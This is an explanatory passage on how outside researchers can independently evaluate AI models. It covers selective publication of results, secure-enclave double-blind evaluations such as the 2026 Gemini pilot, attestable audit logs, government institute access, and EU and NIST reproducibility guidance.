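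A company that controls publication can mislead people by releasing only its best results, even if every number is correct. If it tests 27 equally good models on 100 items, and each has a true success rate of 50%, the top scorer will typically get about 60% by luck. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) mentions a real case in which a leading AI company tested 27 private variants on Chatbot Arena, a ranking based on people's votes, and published only the top scorer. In an owner-run reanalysis, the researcher should therefore receive every completed run at the same time as the company and have a written right to publish.

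### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave, a protected part of a computer, can replace some of this trust with technical checks. The computer's chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the cloud company that owns the computer can't read it. In a process called attestation, the chip uses a secret key from its manufacturer to sign a hash of the enclave's software, and users compare that hash with the one they expect before they send any data. Users still have to trust that the cloud company and the chip's manufacturer won't conspire against them.

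In August 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced that outsiders had tested Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in an enclave, which hid the test prompts from Google and the model's weights from the evaluators. The non-profit AVERI used prompts from the safety benchmark AILuminate that no model had ever processed, on subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran another test with its own private prompts.

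In the procedure Trask and colleagues describe, the model's owner and the evaluator agree to work together, then one of them starts the enclave and pays for it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power. Both check the signed hash. If their programs have to fit together closely, each can give the other a mock model or benchmark to practise on. They then upload the real material and review each other's code, and the enclave runs nothing until both have approved. They choose in advance whether one or both of them will receive the result.

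Either side can black out parts of its code to protect trade secrets. A program then checks that the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. In the pilot, Google's software for running Gemini relied on proprietary components that the team judged too difficult to replace, so AVERI couldn't have all of the code inspected or checked against the list. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Google also hosted the enclave on its own cloud, and its services signed and verified the attestation report.

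The pilot is good evidence that two organisations can complete such a test with real secrets. It is weaker evidence that Google could not have read the prompts if it had tried, because the evaluators depended on Google at several points. Using an independent cloud company would make the arrangement more convincing. An earlier trial in 2024, with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute, used only GPT-2 and five rows of a biology dataset. OpenMined, the non-profit that makes the software used in both trials, acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the 2024 trial protected no confidential material on either side.

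A company could use the same procedure for a retired model, loading it for a single test instead of serving it permanently. The procedure adds less than 5% to the computing needed, and Trask and colleagues say legal agreements and code review are now the main obstacle. But the pilot ran a small model on one graphics chip. The largest models need many connected chips, and an enclave of that size is planned but not yet built.

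*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes running tests in an enclave that makes results harder to suppress. When a test ends, the enclave signs a record that ties the score to hashes of the model, the test code and the dataset, and sends it to a public log, so the company can no longer withhold a bad score. If the company had also published a hash of the model's weights at release, outsiders could confirm years later that the archived model was the one released. The company could still refuse to take part. Whoever hosts the enclave could switch it off before a test ends, so the log should also record when each test starts.

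This design limits reanalysis because it releases only a single combined score, so outsiders can't look at individual responses. The prototype also used a compressed version of Llama 3.1, because the enclave had no graphics chip and too little memory. That version got 51.4% of MMLU questions right, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed model on a graphics chip, and cost about 48 times as much per token. Newer chips avoid most of this slowdown, but a company that compresses a model to fit it into an enclave isn't testing quite the same model.

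### Institutes and people inside the company

Government institutes get access by agreement. In 2024 the US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. These gave it access to new models before and after public release, according to THE Journal's *NIST's U.S. AI Safety Institute to Collaborate with Anthropic and OpenAI* (2024). An institute may also be able to test under conditions that ordinary customers can't get. For example, the UK AI Security Institute ran Claude Mythos 5 without the usual cyber safeguards.

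A university researcher can't use this access directly. An institute could forward requests from other researchers, which would give someone outside the company a say in which tests are worth running. The institute would need permission to publish the results. It would also have to record which version it tested, because a company may change a model between an early test and release.

Some tests require access to a model's weights, such as reading its internal activity while it answers or altering that activity to see how the answer changes. Trask and colleagues say companies usually give this level of access only to evaluators with close ties to them, such as their employees. They know of no outside evaluator who has received an unencrypted copy of a leading company's weights so that a benchmark could stay secret.

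An evaluator inside a company could in principle also examine hidden reasoning and models that the company never releases. But a company that pays evaluators, or can end their access, strongly influences what they publish. An evaluator with another employer and a written right to publish would be more independent, although the company would still control the computers.

### Duties to document and duties to give access

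Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must ensure that their model evaluations are reproducible. According to the International Network, this requirement is in an appendix to the Code's safety and security chapter, which also calls for internal validity and external validity (test results also hold under real conditions). Batzner and colleagues say the EU's AI Act itself requires reproducible risk assessments, but that current tools and reports are not standardised enough for this.

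A company could keep complete records and have its own staff reproduce a result, yet still refuse an outsider's request to repeat the test. The Code deals with access separately, providing for independent evaluators to test some models, with exceptions for models that are about as safe as ones the company has already assessed. This helps regulators and selected evaluators judge the risks of models on the market, but it doesn't entitle any researcher to have a retired model rerun.

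In the United States, NIST AI 800-2 gives voluntary guidance on automated evaluations, and the International Network's advice builds on it. The Network recommends recording the exact code version and numbering each version of an evaluation, so readers can trace a score to the test that produced it. It also warns that a provider may serve a model in a degraded state, and advises evaluators to compare a small first run with published scores. These records would make an owner-run reanalysis much easier, but neither document obliges a company to agree to one.

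| Rule or commitment | Records or material to keep | Access for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Evidence that evaluations are valid and reproducible | Independent evaluators for some models |
| NIST AI 800-2 and the Network's guidance | Logs, versions and settings, as advice | None |
| US agreements of 2024 | Not their main purpose | One government institute |
| Anthropic's commitment of 2025 | Weights and a report on each retired model | None, with a later exception for Opus 3 |

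NIST is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the secrets of both developers and data owners, and expects the work to inform voluntary standards. Such a standard could specify how a company should run an outsider's test, including who checks the model and who receives the result, but the company would still decide whether to run the test.
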